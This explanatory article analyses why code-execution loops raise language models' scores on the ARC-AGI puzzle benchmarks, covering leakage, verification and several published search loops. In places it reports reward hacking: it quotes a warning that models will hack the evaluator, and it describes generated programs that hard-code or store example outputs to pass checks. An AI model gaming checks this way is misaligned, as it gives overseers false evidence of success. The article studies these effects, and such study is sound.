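# Why code-running loops raise language models' scores on novel puzzles: ability, checking or leaked training data

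## The puzzles, the code loop and the explanations for its gains

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up a new skill from a handful of examples, rather than how much it has stored. Each puzzle shows small coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. People can usually do this, but for a long time language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, could not. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet recalls that OpenAI's GPT models took four years to get from 0% to 5%.

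A language model can try to solve such a puzzle in two ways. A *plain model* reasons in writing and then writes out the answer grid, with no tools and no outside program steering it. A model in a *code loop* writes a program, runs it, and revises it based on the result until it submits an answer. Models often score far higher in a code loop. In *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?*, Chakravorty, Manik and Altaner (2026) gave a Python interpreter to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its score on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, rose from 6% to 26%.

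There are three possible explanations for the other 20 points. The model may have been able to solve those puzzles all along but needed the right working conditions. The interpreter may have done all or much of the solving. Or the puzzles, or thousands like them, may have been in the training data. Chakravorty and colleagues conclude that AI companies underreported their best models' abilities by testing them without tools, but if training data explains the gain, the scores with tools are the misleading ones.

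### The puzzle format

An ARC puzzle consists of two or more example pairs (the median is three) and at least one test input. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours, and the solver gets two attempts per test input. Researchers call the scoring rule *pass@2*: a test input counts as solved if either attempt has the right grid shape and the right colour in every cell.

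Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than a real one. The digits stand for colours and 0 is the empty background.

```
         Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

input    5 5 0        0 3 0        4 9 0        0 8 0
         0 2 0        3 0 7        0 4 0        1 0 1
         0 0 5        0 3 0        0 0 4        0 1 0

output   5 5 5        3 3 3        4 4 4        ?
         5 5 5        3 3 3        4 4 4
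         5 5 5        3 3 3        4 4 4
```

The hidden rule is to fill the grid with the most common colour, so the correct answer is nine 1s. An answer with eight 1s and one 8 would score zero.

Infinitely many rules fit three examples, so logic alone does not determine that rule. Chakravorty and colleagues note that the real puzzles also have no well-defined mathematical solution, yet people agree on the answers. The designers rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, the ideas about objects, counting, space and purpose that children have by about age four. An ARC puzzle should require no other knowledge, such as language or facts about the world.

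### Three versions, and who gets to see the puzzles

The first two versions share this format. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take a person about 30 seconds, and many of them could be solved by crude methods. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, pooled the entries to a 2020 competition, none of which used a language model, and found that 49% of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one team. The best single entry solved 20%. The teams mostly used brute-force program search, which runs enormous numbers of short programs and keeps those that fit the examples.

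ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. According to the *ARC-AGI-2* page of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmarks, the designers removed the evaluation puzzles that the 2020 entries had solved. The new puzzles combine several interacting rules or require steps that each depend on the one before. People take a few minutes to solve one. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people. They treat scores below 5% as noise, so GPT-OSS-120B's plain score of 6% is barely above that threshold.

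ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the earlier puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency*. If a first-time human baseline needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent scores min(1.15, *h*/*a*)² on that level. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. Later levels weigh more than early ones, and a cap keeps the total at or below 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking or running code, so an agent with a Python session can simulate a hundred plans and use actions only on the one it plays.

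Each version comes in published and unpublished parts.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can download the *public set* and train on it. The *semi-private set* is unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to companies' servers to test their models. ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep any of the data, but concedes that some may leak over time. ARC Prize never sends the *private set* to an outside model. Competition entries run on it offline, on fixed hardware. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-2 entries get 12 hours on four mid-range graphics processors for 120 puzzles.

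ARC Prize gives models no tools by default on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They receive the puzzle and return a grid, so a commercial model's official score is normally a plain score. For closed models, testers partly have to trust that no tools were used. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that in its own tests, a model could be using tools behind the company's interface without the testers knowing.

Puzzles like these are now within reach of the best systems. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that an offline entry reached 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 in the results of 4 December 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one test set-up and 70.3% in another. The software around the model still changed its score by about 30 points.

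### A code loop at work

One can test a program by running it on the puzzle's examples, where the right outputs are known, but nothing in the puzzle shows whether an answer grid that a model writes directly is right. Jeremy Berman gives this reason in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* for asking his model for Python functions instead of grids, a method with which he held a public ARC record.

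Take the invented puzzle again. A model looks at the first example, sees that 5 beats 2, and guesses that the highest-numbered colour wins:

```
def transform(grid):
    cells = [c for row in grid for c in row if c != 0]
    colour = max(cells)
    return [[colour] * 3 for _ in range(3)]
```

The loop runs this on all three examples. The first output is correct. The second has nine 7s where the puzzle shows nine 3s, so the loop sends the model an error message. The part of the loop that compares the outputs is called the *verifier*. It checks whether a candidate fits the known examples and has no access to the test answer.

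So the model changes one line to `colour = cells[0]`, to try the possible rule that the first colour, reading from the top left, fills the grid. This program reproduces all three examples, so the verifier passes it, but it wrongly returns nine 8s on the test input.

The correct line is `colour = max(cells, key=cells.count)`, which picks the most common colour. It passes the verifier, but so does the wrong program, so nothing inside the loop distinguishes them. The second attempt under pass@2 can help here if the model uses it on a program that gives a different test answer from the first. Another program takes the *last* coloured cell, `cells[-1]`, and also fits every example and gets the test right. It scores the same as the correct program, although no person would call its rule the point of the puzzle.

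A worse case is a program that stores the three example outputs and returns whichever one matches the input. It passes every example without capturing the puzzle's rule. Chakravorty and colleagues warn that language models "will hack the evaluator function if they can", so whoever builds the loop has to watch for this.

In some loops, an outside program prompts the model for many candidates, scores them, and feeds the better ones back with a request for improvements. In others, the model controls when code is run. Chollet and colleagues, surveying the 2025 competition, group these and some related methods as "refinement loops", which use a feedback signal to turn one program into a slightly better one. A model's *harness* is all the software around it, meaning its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying.

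An important feature of the harness is *interleaved thinking*, in which the model reasons between tool calls and keeps its earlier reasoning, so that each result can change the next step. In a sample run from Chakravorty and colleagues, the model proposes a reflection, writes a test, gets an error, proposes gravity instead, tests that, and submits. If the harness deletes the reasoning after each call, the model gets the error message but has to reconstruct why it ran the test.

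ARC-AGI-3 supplies no example pairs, so predictions are checked against earlier observations from the game. In one set of runs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote route-finding programs for a maze game with guards, and a separate script that compared its predictions with what had happened in the game.

### Five explanations for the gain

The *loop gain* is a model's score with the loop minus its score without it, on the same problems. At least five things could produce a gain.

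One possible explanation is **elicitation**, meaning that the model already has the ability and the loop brings it out. An ARC answer can have up to 900 cells, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A model could find the right rule, such as "objects fall until they hit something", and still misplace a cell when writing out the grid. If it writes the rule as ten lines of Python instead, the computer fills in the grid exactly as the rule specifies. The model still does the hard part, finding the rule, though running the code could be counted as extra computation.

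If elicitation explains most of the gain, the plain model's written reasoning should often contain the right rule next to a wrong grid. One or two programs per puzzle should be enough, and more thinking time or a better prompt should let it solve many of the same puzzles. Moghe and Chin (2026) use wording that leans towards this reading in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. They take a model with its extended reasoning switched off and no ARC-specific training, and ask what is "recoverable" through the harness alone. The word "recoverable" implies that the ability was already there.

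**Checking and computation.** The loop may help mainly by letting the model make many wrong tries without using up its submissions. Suppose a model finds the right solution to a puzzle once in twenty tries. With the two attempts of pass@2, the plain model succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95², about 10%. A loop that makes twenty independent tries and submits the first program that fits the examples succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%, even though each try is no more likely to be right. False fits lower this figure somewhat. If another 1% of tries produce a program like `cells[0]`, which fits the examples but fails the test, the loop succeeds about 59% of the time.

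In practice, tries are not independent, and on some puzzles the model will never find the right idea, however often it tries. The calculation only shows how much a verifier can help a model that is usually wrong. If this explanation is right, the gain should grow with the number of tries and shrink sharply if the harness still runs the code but hides whether the output matched.

Search and checking can solve some puzzles without a language model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program-search system with no neural network. It solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with 30 seconds of processor time each, more than GPT-OSS-120B solved in text. Favole and colleagues describe a hybrid by a developer named Dyachenko, in which a language model wrote starting programs for 60 public ARC-AGI-2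 puzzles and solved 2 of them outright. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines programs and keeps the fitter ones, then solved 4 more without further help from the model. Four puzzles is a small number, and both systems search over building blocks that people designed for grid puzzles, so some of the credit belongs to those people.

Writing code does not guarantee a high score, because a verifier can only pick out a good solution if the model has proposed one. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, describes three months of work on models that write Python for ARC-AGI-2, which ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set.

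**Item leakage** is the possibility that the training data included the exact test problems or their solutions. This can happen with public sets without any misconduct, because ARC Prize posts the puzzles and their answers online and training data comes largely from the web.

Leaked training data can shrink or enlarge the gain from a code loop, depending on what leaked. A model that has memorised a puzzle's *answer grid* can write it down without the loop, so the plain score rises and the loop has less to add. If it has memorised a *solution program* instead, the gain grows, because the loop lets the model run the program and submit the output, while a plain model would have to trace it by hand across hundreds of cells. Solution programs for ARC puzzles do circulate; Trelis released datasets of them. The argument that leakage cannot explain a loop gain, because the plain model would have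 benefited too, therefore holds only for answer grids.

**Class exposure** is the possibility that the training data included many problems of the same kind as the test problems, but not the test problems themselves. This has been openly reported in at least one case. According to Chollet, cited in Willison, the version of OpenAI's o3 that scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 had trained on the public training set, which is the intended use of that set.

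Training could cover far more than 400 puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a method in which a model generates new ARC-style puzzles and solves them, a verifier checks the solutions, and the reasoning behind the confirmed ones is used for training. The process can be repeated, up to millions of puzzles. Puzzles can already be generated in large numbers. Chakravorty and colleagues produced 8,000, covering 671 concepts, in a project they began when the best model scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues believe that this kind of exposure, deliberate or not, already helps the leading models, but say they cannot measure how much.

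Exposure helps plain models too, so it can either raise or lower the gain from the loop. In the earlier example with twenty tries, if exposure raises the chance of a right idea from one in a hundred to one in twenty, the plain model goes from 2% to 10% and the loop from 18% to 64%. The gain rises from 16 points to 54. Tricks specific to the class of puzzles, such as a ready-made routine for cropping a grid to its frame, help more when a verifier can sort the good guesses from the bad. But training that taught the model to carry out grid transformations reliably in text would raise the plain score most and reduce the gain. Someone who has studied the puzzles can also write the same tricks into the harness, even if the model hasn't learned them.

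**Trained revision.** Companies train models to work as coding agents, which write code, run it, read the error and fix the code. This may have taught them a general skill of revising from feedback that isn't specific to grid puzzles. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* confirms one part of this explanation, that the company trains its models with private reasoning that is kept between tool calls.

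If this is the main cause, two models with similar scores without the loop could gain very different amounts from it, depending on how much agent training each had. The second program in a run should fix the specific fault in the first rather than be just another guess. Deleting a model's reasoning between calls should lower its scores, and the loop should also help on tasks very different from ARC. OpenAI's figures for GPT-OSS-120B fit that last prediction, with a rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, of 2463 without tools and 2622 with them. But this gain is modest, and checking alone could account for it. A remark by Chakravorty and colleagues about their own training data seems to be stronger evidence. Their synthetic examples went too directly to the solution, leaving out wrong hypotheses and the recovery from them, and this weakened the model wherever it had to replan. This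 suggests that how well a model revises depends partly on its training.

### Why the explanations mix, and what "smarter" means

The five explanations can all be true at once. In a single successful run, class exposure may supply the first idea, the verifier may detect that it fails on example 2, trained revision may repair it, and the interpreter may produce an error-free grid. If any one of these were missing, the puzzle might go unsolved. It therefore makes little sense to assign each explanation a percentage of the gain. In the calculation above, exposure added 8 points to the plain model's score and 46 points to the score of the model in the loop, so its share depends on which other factors are present.

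When a score quadruples, people tend to say the loop made the model smarter, which could mean at least three things. If elicitation is right, the model already had the ability and the plain test underrated it. If checking is right, the model is no smarter than before, but the combined system is better. If trained revision is right, the model did get smarter, but it did so months earlier, during training, and at a skill that a plain test doesn't let it use. The same ambiguity appears in the first line of Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), where a search loop "improves the reasoning capabilities of cheap models by 2x-3x". The scores did rise that much, but it is an open question whether the models' reasoning improved.

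ARC Prize is more careful about GPT-6 Astra's runs with a code sandbox, which it treats as the joint performance of the model and its tools because the human testers had no code interpreter. That seems the right default, though the line between model and harness changes over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. It began as an outside technique used with GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1, so a "plain model" in 2026 includes what would have counted as harness in 2022.

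### Comparing the gain on published and unpublished puzzles

Item leakage is the explanation that lends itself best to a numerical test, because the unpublished sets offer a comparison. Write *P*(*S*) for the plain score on a set of puzzles *S*, and *L*(*S*) for the score with the loop. Then

*G*(*S*) = *L*(*S*) − *P*(*S*)

is the loop gain on that set, and

*D* = *G*(public) − *G*(unpublished)

is the difference between the gain on puzzles that could have leaked and the gain on puzzles that, as far as anyone knows, did not. If the two sets are equally hard and nothing leaked, *D* should be about zero. Memorised solution programs push it up and memorised answer grids push it down.

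Suppose a model scores 10% without the code loop and 40% with it on unpublished puzzles, a gain of 30 points. Suppose also that the public puzzles are equally hard, and that the model solves any puzzle whose leaked solution it can use.

| What leaked from the public set | Plain, public | Loop, public | *G*(public) | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 30 | 0 |
| Answer grids for 20% of puzzles | 28% | 52% | 24 | −6 |
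| Solution programs for 20% | 10% | 52% | 42 | +12 |
| Grids for 20%, programs for another 10% | 28% | 58% | 30 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, the plain model gets the leaked fifth of the puzzles for free and 10% of the rest, which makes 20 + 8 = 28. In general, if answer grids leaked for a share *x* of the puzzles and programs for a separate share *y*, and *G*₀ and *L*₀ are the gain and the loop score without leakage, then

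*D* = −*x* · *G*₀ + *y* · (1 − *L*₀).

The two terms can cancel, as in the last row, where *D* is zero even though nearly a third of the public set has leaked. The raw scores still suggest a leak, because the plain model scores 28% on one set and 10% on an equally hard one, so *D* is of little use without the four scores used to calculate it.

It is also noisy. With 120 puzzles per set and a gain of 30 points, the standard error of each gain is about 4 points even if the loop solves every puzzle that the plain model solved, which makes the standard error of *D* about 6. An observed −6 could easily be chance, and +12 would be suggestive.

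The test can't detect class exposure. A model that has trained on a million ARC-like puzzles has the same advantage on the public and unpublished puzzles, because the designers deliberately made the two sets alike. Subtracting one gain from the other cancels that advantage, so *D* is zero whether the exposure effect is 5 points or 50. Matching the sets more closely makes *D* a fairer test for item leakage but less sensitive to class exposure. Detecting class exposure requires unpublished puzzles *unlike* anything public, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper recommends that benchmark designers build their hidden sets that way from now on. But the hidden puzzles would then differ from the public ones in type as well as in being unpublished, and either difference could produce a non-zero *D*.

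High scores create another problem, because no gain can exceed 100 minus the plain score. If the loop scores 95%, the formula implies that leaked programs for a tenth of the public set would move *D* by only half a point, which is too little to detect.

A ceiling on scores can also produce a nonzero *D* when nothing has leaked. Suppose the loop multiplies the odds of solving any puzzle by six. A plain score of 10% then rises to 40%, a gain of 30 points; 50% rises to 86%, a gain of 36; and 80% rises to 96%, a gain of 16. If the public puzzles are easier, with a plain score of 80% against 50% for the unpublished ones, *D* is −20. Near the floor, the harder set gains less instead, and a plain score of 2% leaves little room to see a difference between the sets.

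So *D* depends on how well the sets match in difficulty, and they match best in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues sorted its puzzles so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between the sets. They also kept older, already public puzzles in the public set and put newly written ones mostly in the hidden sets, so the public puzzles have had more time to leak than the release date suggests. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize expects higher scores on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones and accepts a gap of up to 10 points as normal. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's documents conflict. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games materially easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize calls them harder than the semi-private games in its testing policy and allows for a gap of 15 points. Until that is settled, it is unclear even in which direction to correct a *D* measured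 on those games.

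## Search loops built around language models, 2024 and 2025

Code loops were already producing large gains on ARC-AGI-1 when language models had little or no training as coding agents. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety group Redwood Research, built one around OpenAI's GPT-4o and described it in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). Greenblatt's software prompted GPT-4o for Python programs, ran them and selected the next prompt. GPT-4o did not control when code ran and had no interleaved thinking. A large gain under those conditions cannot come mainly from training models to revise their code.

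### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per puzzle

The loop treats each puzzle as follows.

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as an image and as text. If the grid keeps its size, the text names cells as a spreadsheet does (A7, B3) and lists the connected shapes. The prompt also contains examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt wrote by hand.
2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule and writes a Python program for it, about 5,000 times over.
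3. The software runs every program on the example pairs. If fewer than 32 programs fit them all, it picks the 12 failures whose outputs come closest.
4. GPT-4o sees what each of those 12 programs produced, compares it with the correct output, and tries to fix the code. This yields about 3,000 more programs.
5. The programs that fit every example vote with their outputs on the test input, and the three most popular answers become the submissions.

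The vote offers some protection against programs that fit the examples by accident, because correct programs all give the same test output, while wrong ones can give outputs that differ from each other.

Greenblatt tested the loop on 100 random puzzles from the public evaluation set, after tuning it on other puzzles, and it solved 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. Under the stricter rule of two submissions it solved 48%. Partial versions of the loop did worse:

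| Programs per puzzle | Prompt | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Simple text grids | 25% |
| 1,024 | Best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 | Best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 | Four prompts combined | 37% |
| 5,120, plus about 3,000 revisions | Four prompts combined | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of fresh programs added about 3 points. At that rate, 3,000 more fresh programs would have added only 2 points, whereas 3,000 revisions added 13. So the verifier did more than filter out wrong programs, because GPT-4o could often repair a program after seeing its output, without special training. But Greenblatt did not test revision with the outputs hidden, so part of the benefit may have come from starting with a nearly correct program.

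GPT-4o's training data probably included the public puzzles, so ARC Prize ran Greenblatt's loop on its new semi-private set as well. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives the scores.

| | Public | Semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o in Greenblatt's loop | 42% | 43% |
| Gain | 33 | 38 |
| Best 2020 entry (no language model) | 39% | 17% |

The difference *D* between the two gains is −5 points, with a standard error of about 5, so leaked solution programs probably explain little of the gain. The plain public score is only 9%, so leaked answer grids can't have raised it much.

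The 2020 entry was a brute-force program search with no training data, so leakage can't explain why its score fell by more than half on the semi-private puzzles. Either those puzzles are harder or its author had fitted it too closely to the public ones. ARC Prize suspected a difference in difficulty, among other causes. If the semi-private puzzles are harder, the loop's 43% on them is more impressive, though with only 100 puzzles, some of that score may be luck.

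These figures do not rule out class exposure. The 38-point gain includes the effect of Greenblatt's prompts and text grids as well as the loop, because ARC Prize measured the plain scores with a minimal prompt.

### How often a rare right program turns up

Suppose a model writes a right program once in 1,000 tries, and each try is independent of the others. One sample then contains a right program 0.1% of the time. For 5,000 samples, the chance of at least one is

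1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

About 693 samples are enough for even odds.

If a model writes a correct program once in a million samples, 5,000 samples will include one only 0.5% of the time. If it never writes a correct program, more samples don't help, because the verifier has no correct program to select.

GPT-4o's chance of writing a correct program must vary enormously between puzzles, with some needing a handful of tries and others needing millions. If the chance were one in 1,000 on every puzzle, going from 1,024 to 2,048 programs per puzzle would have raised its score from 64% to 87%. The score actually rose from 30% to 34%. Greenblatt estimated that the full method would need about two million samples per puzzle to reach 70%.

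### Berman's evolutionary search, in Python and then in English

After reading Greenblatt's post, Jeremy Berman wondered whether the best models already had the understanding needed to solve ARC and could use it with enough prompting, an idea known as the elicitation hypothesis. The loop in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* devotes more of its effort to revision than Greenblatt's does. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes 250 Python functions. The software ranks them by how many examples they solve completely, and then by how many cells they get right. The model then receives the best functions, called "parents", along with their mistakes, and tries to improve them. This continues for up to four generations and 500 functions.

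Ranking can discard a useful idea. If thirty functions solve examples 1 and 2 and only one solves example 3, the top ten will all fail example 3. Berman therefore also ran a second track, which puts several parent functions into one prompt, chosen so that each example has a function that handles it well.

According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Berman's evolutionary loop scored 53.6% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% without it. The loop beat Greenblatt's 43% with far fewer programs than the 2,048 per puzzle that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports for Greenblatt's official run. But Berman also had a better model, so evolution may not be the reason for the improvement.

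Berman's own test of evolution was inconclusive. On 60 training puzzles, one generation of 200 functions solved 42 and four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. In the four-generation run, 19 of the 45 solutions came after the first generation, but the single generation of 200 solved almost as many puzzles in total.

In 2025 Berman replaced Python with English. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* explains that ARC-AGI-2 rules were often too intricate to express in clean code. The new loop prompts Grok-4, a reasoning model from the company xAI, for 30 sets of plain-English instructions per puzzle. Another copy of Grok-4 applies each set to the example inputs, and the software compares the resulting grids with the known outputs. If no set solves every example, Grok-4 revises the best five one at a time. If that fails too, it writes five more from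 a prompt that combines the best sets. The loop produces at most 40 sets per puzzle.

Eric Pang, another developer, built an evolutionary loop around Grok-4 at about the same time but kept Python, so the two loops can be compared. The plain scores and Pang's ARC-AGI-1 score come from a table that Kellogg (2025) discusses, and the costs come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

| Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost of the ARC-AGI-2 run |
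|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.7% | 16.0% | |
| Pang's loop (Python) | 77.1% | 26.0% | $476 |
| Berman's loop (English) | 79.6% | 29.4% | $3,648 |

Berman's lead on ARC-AGI-2 is about four puzzles out of 120, too few to show that rules written in English work better than code. But English did at least as well, even though Grok-4 had to follow the rules itself, without an interpreter, and could make mistakes. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require exact execution, at least with a model as strong as Grok-4.

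Both loops check candidates against the examples, which makes checking the more likely cause. But both also use much more computation than a plain answer. With three examples per puzzle, testing 40 sets of instructions takes 120 extra runs of Grok-4. To separate the effect of checking from that of computation, someone would have to generate the same 40 sets and choose among them by vote, without using their scores on the examples.

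Weaker models probably need the interpreter more. Trelis tried English instructions with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, and found that they worked on easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but not on ARC-AGI-2. The loop will reject correct instructions if the model makes mistakes in following them, and Python avoids this because the interpreter carries out the steps instead of the model.

### Trelis: a loop with almost nothing to select

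The three months of work at Trelis that ended at 1.67% began with SOAR, a method that had done well on ARC-AGI-1. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer observe that the fixed abilities of the underlying model limit an evolutionary search. SOAR therefore trains the model on its own search attempts. Even a wrong program can serve as training data, because it is a correct solution to a different puzzle whose outputs match the ones it produces. Trelis reports that a combination of open models trained this way exceeded 55% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

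To get correct programs to train on for ARC-AGI-2, the Trelis developers spent thousands of dollars sampling from stronger models, including GPT-5. They found fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles. Their best competition entry used a 14-billion-parameter model, small for the time, that wrote 64 programs per puzzle and made 32 revisions. It solved the equivalent of two puzzles out of 120.

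Both the model and the search were small. If each try had a one-in-1,000 chance of solving any given puzzle, 96 independent tries per puzzle would solve only about 9% of the puzzles. The final score therefore does not show that the model could never write the right programs. The score of 8 out of 120 is better evidence that good candidates were scarce, because it came from sampling much stronger models heavily.

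On ARC-AGI-2, Trelis also never got more from revising programs than from spending the same effort on new ones. Greenblatt had found the opposite. One of SOAR's developers told Trelis that even on ARC-AGI-1, revision had helped only with models larger than the 14-billion-parameter one. In both cases the small models had useful feedback but could not use it.

Roughly 5–20% of the programs had output grids written into them, sometimes in pieces that a simple filter would miss. The developers eventually trained a classifier to detect these programs and gave them less weight in the vote.

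They suspected that Python was part of the problem. Irregular shapes can be easier to describe in words than in code, and one of them found that solving an evaluation puzzle by hand in Python was much harder than drawing the answer. But Pang's loop reached 26% in Python with Grok-4, so Python cannot explain most of the gap. The stronger model is a more plausible explanation, although Pang's search was different too.

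### Was the intelligence in GPT-4o or in the scaffolding?

Greenblatt's result started an argument about who, or what, had solved the puzzles. Chollet had said that language models are frozen once training ends and do not learn anything from a new problem. Greenblatt replied that three claims cannot all be true:

- Scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Selecting from a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
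- Language models never learn while they are running.

Greenblatt argued that GPT-4o must have worked out something about each puzzle from its examples before the selection began, because selecting among 6,000 random Python programs would not solve the puzzles.

JWS, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the claim that a language model does not learn during a session, because its weights do not change and each new session starts from the same point. Greenblatt replied that the model's internal activations do change as it reads, and that nobody denies that people learn when they hold something in mind for less than a minute. This part of the dispute is mostly about what counts as "learning". A model that worked out a rule from three examples could solve an ARC puzzle even if it forgot the rule afterwards.

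The more substantial objection was that the intelligence came from Greenblatt. JWS pointed to the text grids, the hand-written reasoning and the specialised prompts, and expected this scaffolding to make a system less useful on other tasks. Greenblatt agreed that he deserved some of the credit, but compared the text grids to tools that help a blind person see. GPT-4o often misread colours and shapes in the images, and a person who saw that badly would struggle with the puzzles too.

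In the table of partial versions, the loop solved 25% of the puzzles with simple text grids and 1,024 programs, and the best prompt raised this to 30%. The elaborate grid descriptions therefore account for a fairly small part of the score at that number of programs. But even the simple version included hand-written reasoning, so the comparison does not remove all of Greenblatt's help.

Another commenter in the same discussion proposed a test: if the intelligence is in the scaffolding, a weaker model should do just as well with it. Greenblatt predicted that GPT-2 or GPT-3 would score almost nothing, because they can barely write code. In a similar comparison, Imbue later reported that its code-evolution method scored 34% on ARC-AGI-2 with an open-weight model and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the choice of model matters a great deal. But GPT-4o without the loop scored only 5% on the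 semi-private puzzles, so the scaffolding matters too, and neither accounts for all of the 43%.

Others objected to the amount of search. Mitchell, in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, asked how much brute-force computation a method can use before it violates the spirit of the benchmark. ARC Prize argued that people consider only a few solutions, and that a system needing 100 guesses only appears intelligent. In the comments at Redwood Research, a sceptic wanted to see good results with fewer than 500 programs. Greenblatt reported a score of 36% with about 256 programs, using an improved version of the method and two submissions per puzzle.

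By September 2025 Berman's loop needed at most 40 candidates, on harder puzzles. This count is a misleading measure of how much the process relies on brute force, because a reasoning model such as Grok-4 can try and discard many ideas in its written reasoning before it offers a candidate. Some of the search may have moved from the loop into the model.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post relayed Chollet's view that a language model combined with a code interpreter is a "neurosymbolic" system. The neural network guides the search, and the symbolic part, ordinary code, checks the results. Greenblatt objected that if any use of Python makes a system neurosymbolic, the claim that such systems are necessary means little. Another commenter replied that a language model could still disprove the claim by scoring highly while writing its answer grids directly.

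About a year later, plain Grok-4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, well above both 2024 loops. A high score on those puzzles evidently did not require an outside interpreter. It is unclear from the score whether Grok-4 had become better at reasoning in general or had trained on many puzzles of the same kind.

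## The same models with and without a Python session on ARC-AGI-2

By 2025 language models could run their own code, so a loop no longer needed an outside program to execute each candidate and write the next prompt. In February 2026 Chakravorty and colleagues published an experiment that tested three models on ARC-AGI-2 with and without a Python session, using the same weights both times. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 6% without the session to 26% with it.

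*Solving ARC AGI 2 with interleaved thinking and stateful IPython REPL* (2026) describes how its team discovered the effect of a Python session by accident. One member, posting as steinsgate, recalls that the project began in the summer of 2025 as an entry for the ARC Prize. The team planned to train a small model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic puzzles by rewarding correct solutions, but it produced none to reward. They then looked for a stronger open model whose successful runs it could imitate. They expected GPT-OSS-120B to score about 0% on ARC-AGI-2, but with a Python session it reached scores they had not thought possible for a model of its size.

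The set-up is much simpler than the search loops of 2024. One prompt explains the task and describes the kinds of rules that ARC puzzles typically use. The examples and test inputs are already loaded in a Python session, which keeps its variables between calls. The model runs any code it chooses and finishes by submitting a function that turns an input grid into an output grid. No outside software ranks candidates or prompts the model to repair them. The verifier is usually a line of code that the model writes to compare its function's output with a known example. Each model attempts every puzzle twice, giving the two answers that pass@2 allows.

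| Model | Puzzles | Plain | With Python | Gain | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 6.11% | 26.38% | 20.3 | $0.23 → $0.47 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 120 | 3.06% | 10.56% | 7.5 | $0.22 → $1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 107 | 59.81% | 73.36% | 13.6 | $2.05 → $5.22 |

All the puzzles come from the public evaluation set. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain amounts to about 24 more puzzles out of 120.

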